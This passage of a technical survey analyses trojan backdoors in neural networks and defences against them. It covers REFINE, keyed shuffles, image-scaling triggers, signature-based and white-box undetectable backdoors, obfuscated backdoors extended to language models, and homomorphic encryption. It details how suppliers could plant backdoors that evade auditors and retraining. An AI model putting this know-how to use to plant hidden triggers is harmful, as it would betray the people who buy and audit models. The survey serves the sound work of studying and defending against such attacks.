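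Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that the defender doesn't know which features belong to the trigger, so a defence has to alter all of them, including those the network needs to recognise the object. Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger and then remove it. That worked against a solid patch, but when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, the reconstruction looked quite different from the real trigger.

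The deeper cause, on their account, is that the meaning of the network's outputs stays fixed. A picture of a ship must still make the network answer "ship", so it has to keep looking like a ship to that network, and a defence gentle enough for that may also leave the trigger intact. They support the argument with a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x) - F(\tilde x)\|_2 \le 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\; W_1(\mu, \tilde\mu).$$

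Here $F$ gives the network's probabilities for the $K$ classes, $x$ is an image and $\tilde x$ is its transformed version. $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ are the distributions of the network's features before and after the transformation. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the features must move to turn one distribution into the other. $\alpha$ reflects how closely $\tilde x$ depends on $x$. Chen and colleagues take the formula to mean that a defence that barely moves the features cannot change the network's answer to a triggered image by much.

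The inequality is false as stated. If the transformation replaces each image with an unrelated one drawn at random from the same collection, the two distributions are identical and $\alpha$ is 1, so the right-hand side is zero. Yet the network's answer changes whenever the two images belong to different classes. But the informal argument does not depend on the theorem, and the experiments are a better test of that argument.

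### How REFINE changes the meaning of the outputs

REFINE assumes a defender who has a possibly trojaned network and a supply of unlabelled clean images like those it was trained on. The defender leaves the network's weights alone and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random relabelling of the classes in which no class keeps its own name. In one example from the paper, the output "cat" now means "ship".
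2. Run the original network on the clean images and record its answers as provisional labels.
3. Train a second network, a U-Net, to redraw each image so that the original network's answer, after relabelling, matches the provisional label.
4. From then on, pass every input through the U-Net, then the original network, then the relabelling.

In step 3, the U-Net's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{sup}.$$

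The first term penalises wrong answers. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, pulls redrawn images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

Because of the relabelling, the U-Net has to turn a photograph of a ship into an image that the old network classifies as a cat, so it doesn't need to preserve the ship's appearance or a trigger patch in the corner. The redrawn images look meaningless to people.

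Chen and colleagues tested seven kinds of trojan. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for four of them, and the last row gives the range of clean accuracy across those four. ZIP blurs images and repairs them with a diffusion model, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger.

| Trigger | No defence | Shrinking | BDMAE | ZIP | BTI-DBF | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 100% | 13.37% | 3.18% | 19.06% | 5.60% | 0.78% |
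| Faint picture over the whole image | 100% | 5.94% | 84.80% | 3.72% | 61.52% | 1.73% |
| Slight warping | 99.97% | 34.79% | 99.92% | 7.58% | 4.37% | 0.97% |
| Rotation or shift (BATT) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.89% | 4.80% | 1.21% |
| Clean accuracy | 91–92% | 84–86% | 87–92% | 82% | 87–90% | 90–91% |

Each of the other defences failed badly against at least one trigger or lowered accuracy by several points. REFINE kept the attack success rate below 3% for all seven trojans, both on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes from ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by at most three points on CIFAR-10. In the paper's ImageNet results, clean accuracy rose by less than one point for three trojans and fell for the other four, with the largest drop from 71.64% to 67.11%, although the paper reports an improvement.

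When Chen and colleagues left out the relabelling, clean accuracy stayed high, but six of the seven trojans still succeeded on 63% to 99.5% of triggered images. This fits their explanation of the trade-off. But part of the improvement from relabelling could come from how they count successes. Suppose the attacker's target is "cat" and the trigger survives the U-Net. The old network outputs "cat", the relabelling changes it to "ship", and the attack counts as a failure even though the trojan worked and the final label may well be wrong. The results tables do not include the share of triggered images that the system classifies correctly, which would show how much of the improvement is real. Plots for the solid patch do show similar features for clean and triggered images, which suggests that REFINE removes that trigger.

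### Adaptive attacks on REFINE and its costs

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows how REFINE works. To prepare the trojaned network for it, the attacker picks a random relabelling, attaches a U-Net, and continues to train the network so that both the trojan's loss and REFINE's loss are low. The attacker hopes the defender's U-Net will then have little left to learn and will leave the trigger intact. The attack success rate under REFINE was still only 0.98% on CIFAR-10 and 1.09% on ImageNet. The extra training also lowered the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.74% to 84.53%, which might deter people from using the network.

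Chen and colleagues attribute this to the defender's freedom to choose a relabelling and train a U-Net that the attacker cannot predict. The relabelling therefore works somewhat like a key that the defender chooses after the attacker has finished. For ten classes, there are 1,334,961 relabellings in which no class keeps its label. The attacker in this test prepared for only one guess, so the test is as weak as trying made-up keys against a shuffling defence. An attacker might do better by preparing for many relabellings at once, much as hardened triggers are made to work in many positions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REFINE has no theoretical guarantee and that a more advanced attack might get past it.

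The defence also needs a lot of clean images. Against the solid patch, accuracy was 91.20% when the defender had as many images as the whole CIFAR-10 training set, 83.93% with a fifth as many, and, in a separate test, 78.02% with a tenth as many. The images can come from a somewhat different source. Accuracy was 88.39% with pictures of the same ten classes from another collection. Training the U-Net took 37 minutes on one graphics card.

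A defender with that many images could more simply train a new network to copy the trojaned network's scores on clean images. Chen and colleagues did this as a first step in protecting networks whose weights the defender cannot see. Even without REFINE, six of the seven trojans succeeded on fewer than 5% of triggered images in these copies. The copies' accuracy on clean images was 90% to 93%, compared with 87% to 90% for the original networks with REFINE. The warping trojan still worked on 99.84% of triggered images in the copy, but almost never under REFINE.

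### A trigger under a keyed shuffle

A keyed pixel shuffle changes images far more than a flip does, but that does not necessarily make it a good defence against trojans. There seem to be no published experiments that plant a trojan in a network protected by a keyed shuffle, so the analysis below is based on the definitions. Its conclusions depend on whether the attacker acts before or after the owner chooses the key.

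Suppose first that an attacker slips poisoned images into a training set, and the owner then shuffles the whole set with one key and trains on it. Take greyscale blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and a key that rearranges each block like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} d & a \\ b & c \end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker's trigger fills one block with a white pixel at the top left and three black ones. After the shuffle it becomes

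$$\begin{pmatrix} 255 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 255 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The white pixel ends up at the top right in every poisoned image, so the network can learn to connect this pattern with the attacker's label. Later, the attacker submits a photograph with the original trigger, and the owner's system shuffles the trigger into the pattern the network has learned, so the attacker never needs the key.

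Faint triggers get through in the same way, because shuffling a blend of a photograph and a trigger gives the same blend of the shuffled photograph and the shuffled trigger.

A shuffle may still make a trojan more sensitive to position. If the attacker moves the trigger one pixel to the right, it straddles two blocks. Its left half fills the right-hand column of one block, and the shuffle turns that block into

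$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 255 \\ c & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ 255 & c \end{pmatrix}.$$

The white pixel is now at the bottom left, next to values from the photograph, and the network has not learned this pattern. But the attacker can avoid the problem by moving the trigger only in whole blocks, or by poisoning images with the trigger in every alignment (four for 2-by-2 blocks, 16 for 4-by-4 blocks). A plain white square large enough to cover several blocks is even simpler, since a block of identical pixels looks the same after any shuffle. An outside trainer who receives only shuffled images could use that trigger too, by adding white blocks to some of them. A white square in an ordinary photograph would later set off the trojan.

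The owner could disrupt these triggers by using a new key for every image, but this makes the network much less accurate. In *Adversarial Test on Learnable Image Encryption* (2019), the error rate on test images was 16.6% with one key and 50.6% with different keys. A transformation like LINAC, which fits a small network to each whole image, might not turn a fixed patch into a fixed pattern. It is an open question whether a classifier could still learn the trigger from images transformed this way.

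### A trojan planted before the owner chooses a key

If the owner downloads a network that already has a trojan and then protects it with a keyed shuffle, they have to retrain it on shuffled images. The result depends on whether the trojan survives that retraining.

Several keyed defences, including the random ensembles of Iijima and colleagues, start from downloaded networks. MaungMaung and colleagues' design looks especially risky because it retrains only the first and last layers, leaving any trojan in the frozen layers between them unchanged.

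The first layer could even restore the trigger. If the matrix $E$ is the downloaded first layer and the matrix $P$ shuffles the pixels of each patch $x$, then a retrained first layer equal to $EP^{-1}$ gives

$$(EP^{-1})(Px) = Ex.$$

If the first layer learned to undo the shuffle completely, the frozen layers would receive exactly what they received before the owner added it, and the original trigger would work on the protected system. Training pushes the first layer to do this, because undoing the shuffle recovers the accuracy of the downloaded network. The defended network's lower accuracy suggests that the first layer undoes the shuffle only partly, so the trojan might also be weaker. A retrained last layer could map the trigger to a different class or remove its effect.

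Evidence on ordinary retraining, without a key, is mixed. Liu and colleagues retrained their trojaned digit readers on 12,000 clean, labelled examples, after which only 5.9% of triggers worked. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) also found that retraining on a small amount of trusted data can greatly weaken a trojan. But in a test by Chen and colleagues, a patch trojan still succeeded on 91.67% of triggered images after retraining, and Xu and colleagues found that 30 rounds of retraining barely affected their rotation trojan. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments to compare 16 ways of removing trojans. Protection varied considerably between settings, and most newer methods did not improve substantially on two early ones.

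Retraining a network to work with a key may erase more of a trojan than ordinary retraining, because the network has to adapt to changed inputs. An experiment could test this by retraining two copies of a trojaned network on the same clean images, applying the secret shuffle to the inputs of only one. If the trojan weakened equally in both, the owner could get the same benefit from ordinary retraining, without a key or the loss of accuracy that the shuffle causes.

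### Triggers that appear only after downscaling

Preprocessing can also help an attacker. Photographs are usually larger than the images a network accepts, so software shrinks them first, often to 224 by 224 pixels. Some scaling methods use only a few of the original pixels. An attacker who changes just those pixels can make a large image that looks normal to a person but shows something else once it is shrunk.

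Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used this to hide triggers. The attacker starts with a large clean image $S$ and a small image $T$ that contains the trigger, then looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes one shrink into the other:

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S + \Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

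They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256 by 256 pixels and hid a black square that appeared when TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, shrank them back to 32 by 32. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the trojan worked almost perfectly, and hiding the trigger did not lower the trojan's success rate. The changes left some odd noise in the corner of the large image, but people could easily miss it at a glance.

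An attacker can use image scaling to hide the trigger in the images submitted to a finished system or in the training images. Hiding it in the training images is useful against a company that inspects its training data. The inspectors see a normal photograph of a road sign with the wrong label, while the network learns from a shrunken version that shows a sticker on the sign. A real sticker on a real sign can then set off the trojan without the attacker having to exploit scaling again.

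The attacker has to know the scaling method and the size of the network's input. Neither is much of a secret, since the common libraries offer only a few methods and an attacker can work out both by sending test images. The method also has to skip enough pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a bound on the share $r$ of pixels that affect the result:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h \sigma_v}{\beta_h \beta_v}.$$

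Here $\beta$ is the factor by which the image shrinks, and $\sigma$ is the width in pixels of the window the method reads for each output pixel. The subscripts stand for horizontal and vertical. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the image shrank by a factor of 8 and the window was 2 pixels wide, so at most 4 out of every 64 pixels, or one in 16, affected the output. An attacker can lower this share by submitting a larger image.

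The fix is to scale images with a method that reads every pixel. Area scaling sets each output pixel to the plain average of all the input pixels it covers. At a factor of 8, an attacker who wants one black pixel in the small image has to blacken all 64 pixels it covers, so the trigger is just as visible in the large image. The Pillow library widens its window as the image shrinks for every method except nearest-neighbor scaling, which copies the nearest pixel. Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people images that hid a whole second picture. The participants always noticed the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's wider windows, but they missed it in most of the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow at factors above 5.

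If the scaling method has to stay, a filter can first replace each pixel that the method will read with the median of the surrounding pixels. An attacker would then have to change about half of the pixels in each neighbourhood. The filter takes longer on larger images.

A company can also try to detect manipulated images by shrinking them, enlarging them again and comparing the result with the original. The detectors available in 2020 missed small triggers, which hardly affect the comparison. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports newer detectors that perform well even when only a small part of the image is manipulated. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most scaling defences become ineffective when an attack exploits weaknesses in the network as well as in the scaling. That study did not concern trojans, but a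 trojan is a weakness in the network. A trigger that is already faint at full size, like a blended picture, does not need scaling to hide it and could pass through area scaling largely intact.

A keyed shuffle would not block a hidden trigger either, because the system shuffles the image after shrinking it, when the trigger is already in place.

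## Backdoors and robust classifiers built from digital signatures

An ordinary trojan reacts to a pattern the network has learned, so anyone who sees a triggered image can copy the trigger. A supplier who edits the network directly can instead use a digital signature as the trigger, which nobody else can forge. Signatures can also help a defender by making adversarial examples infeasible to find, even though they exist. Both constructions have security proofs, unlike the keyed shuffles.

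### How signatures work

A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. As with encryption, cryptographers define its security through a game. The attacker gets the public key and can request signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a message and a valid signature that it was not given for that message. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

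### A network that checks signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and charge applicants for advice on which tiny details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee approval.

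The first construction uses a simple checksum. The supplier divides the input values into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each. The bit determines whether the number of non-negative values in that group must be odd or even, and the backdoor opens only if every group meets its condition. An ordinary input passes by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, so tests on normal data will almost never trigger the backdoor. The supplier can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one value per group. But the secret bits are in the network, so anyone who inspects it can use the backdoor too.

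A signature avoids this problem because the network needs only the public key. The supplier treats each input as three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$, where $w$ is most of the input, $y$ is a single bit and $\sigma$ has room for a signature of $n$ bits. If $h$ is the honest classifier, with answers $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y), \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

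To use the backdoor, the supplier leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits, however long the input is. In a photograph, these bits could be the lowest bits of some pixel values, where nobody would see the difference.

The supplier can do this to any finished network without the training data, since a neural network can carry out any computation that a logic circuit can. Further training may not help the owner. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. (An owner who noticed that training had no effect at all would have good reason to be suspicious.)

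### What queries and triggered inputs give away

An auditor who can query the backdoored network and the honest one on any input will see different answers only when the input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input would require forging a signature, even if the auditor has read the public key from the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient auditor can detect it through queries alone.

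Robustness testing would miss this backdoor. Even if the honest network had no adversarial examples, every input to the backdoored network would have an adversarial example nearby. Neither PGD nor any other efficient attack would find it, so an auditor would conclude that the network was robust.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Suppose an observer uses triggered inputs to produce a new adversarial example. If the example contains a valid signature, the observer has forged it. If it doesn't, the observer did not need the supplier's triggered inputs. They could have put their own public key into a copy of the network, made triggered inputs with the matching secret key, and applied the same method to those. An example without a valid signature works equally well on the original network, because both networks give $h$'s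 answer for such inputs.

These guarantees do not hide the verification circuit from someone who examines the network's structure. An inspector might well find it and reject the network, but still could not trigger the backdoor.

### Poisoned data cannot plant a signature check

An attacker who only contributes training data cannot plant this kind of backdoor, according to a theorem in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). If training on some number of labelled examples teaches a network to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many examples of the same kind can run the same training to get a trigger detector. If no efficient method can learn the trigger rule from examples, training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work.

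Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's detectors reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

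The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get before an attack. It also covers only attacks that introduce the secret rule through the labels. A supplier can still write a signature check into the weights, so a buyer needs to know who has handled the finished network as well as where the data came from.

### Signatures hidden in photographs

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. The attacker hides a short message containing the correct label, along with its signature, in the lowest bits of the pixel values. Software running beside the network extracts both and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the software replaces the network's answer with the class listed just before the correct one.

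With valid signatures, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. A single wrong pixel prevented the trigger from working, and accuracy stayed normal.

The signature has to fit in the image. Ed25519, a common scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which fit into the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, designed to withstand quantum computers, needs more than 19,000 bits, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on ImageNet. Decoding then took up to 25.8 times as long as running the ResNet-18. Because the system has to look for a signature in every image, a buyer could notice that the classifier was suspiciously slow. The formal definition of undetectability covers only the network's answers, not its timing. A buyer who opened the files would also easily find the separate checking software.

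Ngo and colleagues put the same signature check to three protective uses:

- **Watermarking.** The owner assigns secret labels to 100 pictures and signs them. With the signatures, the model gave the secret label every time. Without them, it did so for 14% of the pictures on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.
- **Authentication.** The model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.26% with the key and 9.91% without it.
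- **Tracing leaks.** Each of 100 users gets a copy with different secret labels. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly, and no copy matched more than 23% of another user's labels on CIFAR-10.

All three work only if the adversary can query the model but not take it apart, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. Yet their watermarking scenario includes a thief who steals the model's files with malware and could therefore run the classifier without the signature check. The authentication protocol also has users send their secret signing keys to the system, which loses the main advantage of signatures. Users could instead sign each request on their own machines and send only the signature.

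### A backdoor hidden in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a different backdoor that is white-box undetectable: even an auditor who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect it. It applies to random Fourier features, an older method that trains only the last layer of a small network. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right),$$

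where each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, $b_i$ is a random shift, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is an inner product. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

A dishonest supplier trains the network as instructed but draws the lists $g_i$ from a special distribution, chosen so that the inner product $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ with a secret list $k$ is always close to halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, plus full turns that have no effect. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

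Without $k$, the lists look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would let a quantum computer solve lattice problems that are assumed to be hard in much of post-quantum cryptography. The supplier could still prove that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because they tampered only with the random numbers. A customer who can check the computation should therefore supply the random numbers too.

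Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who has an input and its triggered version can subtract the input from the triggered version to get $k$, then use it on any input. The proof does not cover networks in which gradient descent trains every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, under a different assumption.

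Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, implemented the construction using two standard Python libraries. In their main test, inputs had 64 values and the key changed ten of them. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate on normal inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed 86.9% of its answers. This version allowed the inner products to fall about 0.1 away from the halfway point. Reducing that distance to 0.001 raised the share of changed answers to between 99.8% and 99.9%.

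A made-up key changed about 49% of the answers. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but it also suggests that the classifier was already fragile. If the made-up key was as large as the real one, an attacker with query access could flip an answer by trying a few random changes. The real key's advantage is that it almost always works on the first attempt.

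Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the answers, found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because general checks, such as whether the weights follow a bell curve, are not designed to find a hidden direction. Two clean models passed the same comparison, which suggests that the tests avoid false alarms but not that they would detect a backdoor. Collins and colleagues say they chose small dimensions, up to 128, for convenience and cannot show that these are cryptographically secure. They also did not test auditors who adapt their queries. They note that an attacker who repeatedly adds the same list to different inputs might leave a pattern in the system's logs.

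### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, achieve both for networks that the supplier obfuscates before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but its code is unintelligible. Their method uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs if the programs are the same size and give the same output on every input.

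To protect trade secrets, an honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back. A dishonest supplier adds a backdoor check to the circuit before obfuscating it. The backdoor opens if the low-order bits of the input contain both a secret seed $s^*$ and a valid signature of the rest of the input. The circuit stores $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ instead of the seed itself. The pseudorandom generator PRG stretches a seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones.

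The proof compares the backdoored network with the honest one in two steps:

1. Replace the stored value $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ with a truly random string of $2\lambda$ bits. No efficient auditor can notice the change, because the generator is secure.
2. There are only $2^\lambda$ seeds but $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the random string matches some seed with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. Otherwise the check can never succeed, and the circuit gives the same answers as the honest one. Obfuscation then makes the two indistinguishable.

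The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by hiding the seed in the text, for example in the choice of deliberate typos, but this version has no signatures. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical. They compare the backdoored network with one that an honest supplier has obfuscated, so a buyer who refuses obfuscated networks avoids this attack.

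### Whether preprocessing removes the trigger

Small changes to the input can easily destroy a signature hidden in its low-order bits. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest adding noise to images, or using a second language model to correct typos, but they expect that modified attacks could defeat these defenses.

Suppose noise flips each hidden bit with a probability of 10%. A 512-bit signature then survives intact with probability $0.9^{512}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-24}$. But the supplier can protect it with an error-correcting code, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. A simple code stores each bit 15 times and takes a majority vote. Each decoded bit is then wrong about 0.003% of the time, and the whole signature survives about 98% of the time. This takes 7,680 bits, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 values to hide them in. The supplier would have to protect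 the signed message in the same way.

A defender can instead overwrite the lowest bit of every value at random. No code can recover data from bits that are pure noise, and no value changes by more than 1/255. The supplier would then have to use higher bits, where changes are easier to see. A defender who doesn't know which bits the supplier chose may add enough noise to lower accuracy.

A keyed shuffle would also disrupt the signature by moving its bits away from the positions the network reads. But a supplier who expected a shuffle inside 4-by-4 blocks could store one bit per block by giving all 48 values in the block the same lowest bit, which no such shuffle would change. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 3,136 of these blocks, enough for a 512-bit signature.

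Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a version of randomised smoothing that averages the network's outputs over the noisy copies. If the noise is much larger than the supplier's change, the averages for the original and triggered inputs are almost the same. This holds for any network, but the averages are accurate only if the correct output changes smoothly with the input. More noise lowers accuracy, and a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change.

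### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out a further weakness of smoothing. A supplier can corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input, so that averaging over it gives a stable but wrong answer. The neighbourhood can be such a small part of all possible inputs that accuracy tests do not detect the problem.

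Their alternative is to query the network at random points elsewhere and work out the answer from those. They illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks for

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\, +,\, P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two $u$'s cancel, so the result is correct if all three calls are correct. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most about 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

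The same trick works for a network that predicts a linear function. Suppose the correct output is $3x_1 + 2x_2$, and a backdoor makes the network return 0 instead of 14 for the input $(4, 1)$. The user could pick $(10, -3)$ at random, query the network on it and on the sum $(14, -2)$, and subtract the first answer from the second to get $38 - 24 = 14$. The actual method chooses its random points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, because the network is known to be accurate only on those.

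Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. For these functions, the defender corrects one answer at a time. For some yes-or-no functions of bits, including those that depend on only a few bits and those that a shallow decision tree can compute, the defender can also produce a complete clean model. The defender needs only query access, and the assumptions concern the data, so the supplier cannot break them by building the network differently. The methods guarantee that the corrected answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor, though an individual answer may still be wrong.

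These conditions exclude most uses of image classifiers, because nobody knows a formula for computing the label of one photograph from the labels of randomly chosen others. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real networks.

### Adversarial examples that exist but are hard to find

A signature can also protect a classifier if the classifier accepts only signed inputs. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start from any classification task and a classifier with adversarial examples. They create a related task by extending each example $x$:

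1. Generate a new pair of keys for this example.
2. Sign $x$ with the secret key.
3. Attach the signature and the public key to $x$, storing the public key in an error-correcting code.

The new classifier checks the signature using the attached public key. If the check fails, the classifier reports tampering. Otherwise it ignores the attachments and classifies $x$ as before.

The attacker starts with a correctly signed example and may change only a limited number of its entries. Changing $x$ makes the signature invalid, and an efficient attacker cannot forge a new one. Replacing the public key with the attacker's own would let the attacker sign the changed $x$, but the code makes any two valid keys differ in so many places that the swap exceeds the limit. Changing only the signature doesn't affect the label.

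An attacker with unlimited computing power could alter $x$ and try every possible signature until one was valid. Signatures are short in this construction, so the result would still be within the limit on changes to the input. Adversarial examples therefore exist, but efficient attackers cannot find them. LINAC also tries to make this search difficult, but there is no proof that it succeeds.

When each example uses new keys, the examples contain everything the learner needs, and anyone can generate more of them. With a single key pair, the learner would have to get the public key from elsewhere, and only the holder of the secret key could create examples.

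Some systems, such as a car reading a road sign, have to give an answer even when the input looks tampered with. For this setting, Garg and colleagues construct a task with two classes and no option to report tampering. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against its classifier, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time. Garg and colleagues also prove that any such gap requires problems that are hard on average, much as cryptography does.

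The construction does not transfer directly to ordinary photographs, which arrive without signatures. A camera could sign each picture, but even harmless compression or resizing would invalidate the signature. An attacker who submits their own photographs could alter a picture, then generate a new key pair and sign the result. Garg and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker starts from someone else's signed example and can change only a small part of it. A system could accept only keys from trusted cameras, but this measure, like authenticated encryption, would not stop a misleading sticker on a road sign. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can make image classifiers more robust in practice.

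## Inference on homomorphically encrypted inputs

Homomorphic encryption hides an input from the server but lets the server run a neural network on it. A signature shows who sent an input but leaves it readable, and a keyed shuffle leaves many of its properties visible. According to *Activate Me!* (2025), cryptographers proposed homomorphic encryption in 1978, and in 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could handle any computation. The paper names CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers, as the most suitable for machine learning.

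Classifying one photograph takes five steps:

1. The client generates a secret key and a set of evaluation keys, and gives the evaluation keys to the server. They let the server compute on ciphertexts but not decrypt them.
2. The client encrypts the pixel values and sends the ciphertext.
3. The server runs each layer of the network on the ciphertext. It usually has the weights in readable form, but everything it computes from the photograph stays encrypted.
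4. The server returns one encrypted score for each class.
5. The client decrypts the scores and picks the highest.

With homomorphic encryption, the client holds the key and the server is the adversary. It is therefore an alternative to scrambled prompts and encoded images, but not to the shuffles that defend a classifier or lock a model. In those cases, the operator or owner holds the key, and the adversary is a user or a thief.

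### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

A ciphertext is a pair $(a, b)$. The client picks $a$ at random and computes

$$b = as + m + e \mod q,$$

where $s$ is the secret key, $m$ the message and $e$ a small random error. "Mod $q$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$. Anyone who knows $s$ can calculate $b - as$, which equals $m + e$.

Real schemes use keys with thousands of entries, but a single number is enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the key is $s = 321$ and $q = 1{,}000{,}000$. The client multiplies each value by 100 before encrypting it, so an error of 1 or 2 affects only the second decimal place.

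| Value | $a$ | $b$ | $b - 321a$ mod 1,000,000 | Divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,204 | 386,786 | 302 | 3.02 |
| 5 | 5,113 | 641,772 | 499 | 4.99 |
| Sum | 6,317 | 28,558 | 801 | 8.01 |

The server can compute the last row without the key by adding the two values of $a$ and the two values of $b$, keeping only the last six digits of each sum. It can also multiply a ciphertext by a weight it knows. For a neuron that gives the two inputs weights of 2 and 4, it doubles the first pair, quadruples the second and adds them. The result decrypts to 2,600, which represents 26, the value of $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 5$.

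Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work. The product of the two hidden values is

$$(b_1 - a_1 s)(b_2 - a_2 s) = b_1 b_2 - (a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1)s + a_1 a_2 s^2.$$

The server can calculate $b_1 b_2$, $a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1$ and $a_1 a_2$ from the ciphertexts. In this example, they are 424,792, 330,306 and 156,052. The client substitutes $s = 321$ and gets 150,698. Both factors carried a scale of 100, so the client divides by 10,000, which gives 15.07 instead of 15. Real schemes use an evaluation key to turn the three numbers back into a pair, because ciphertexts would otherwise grow with every multiplication.

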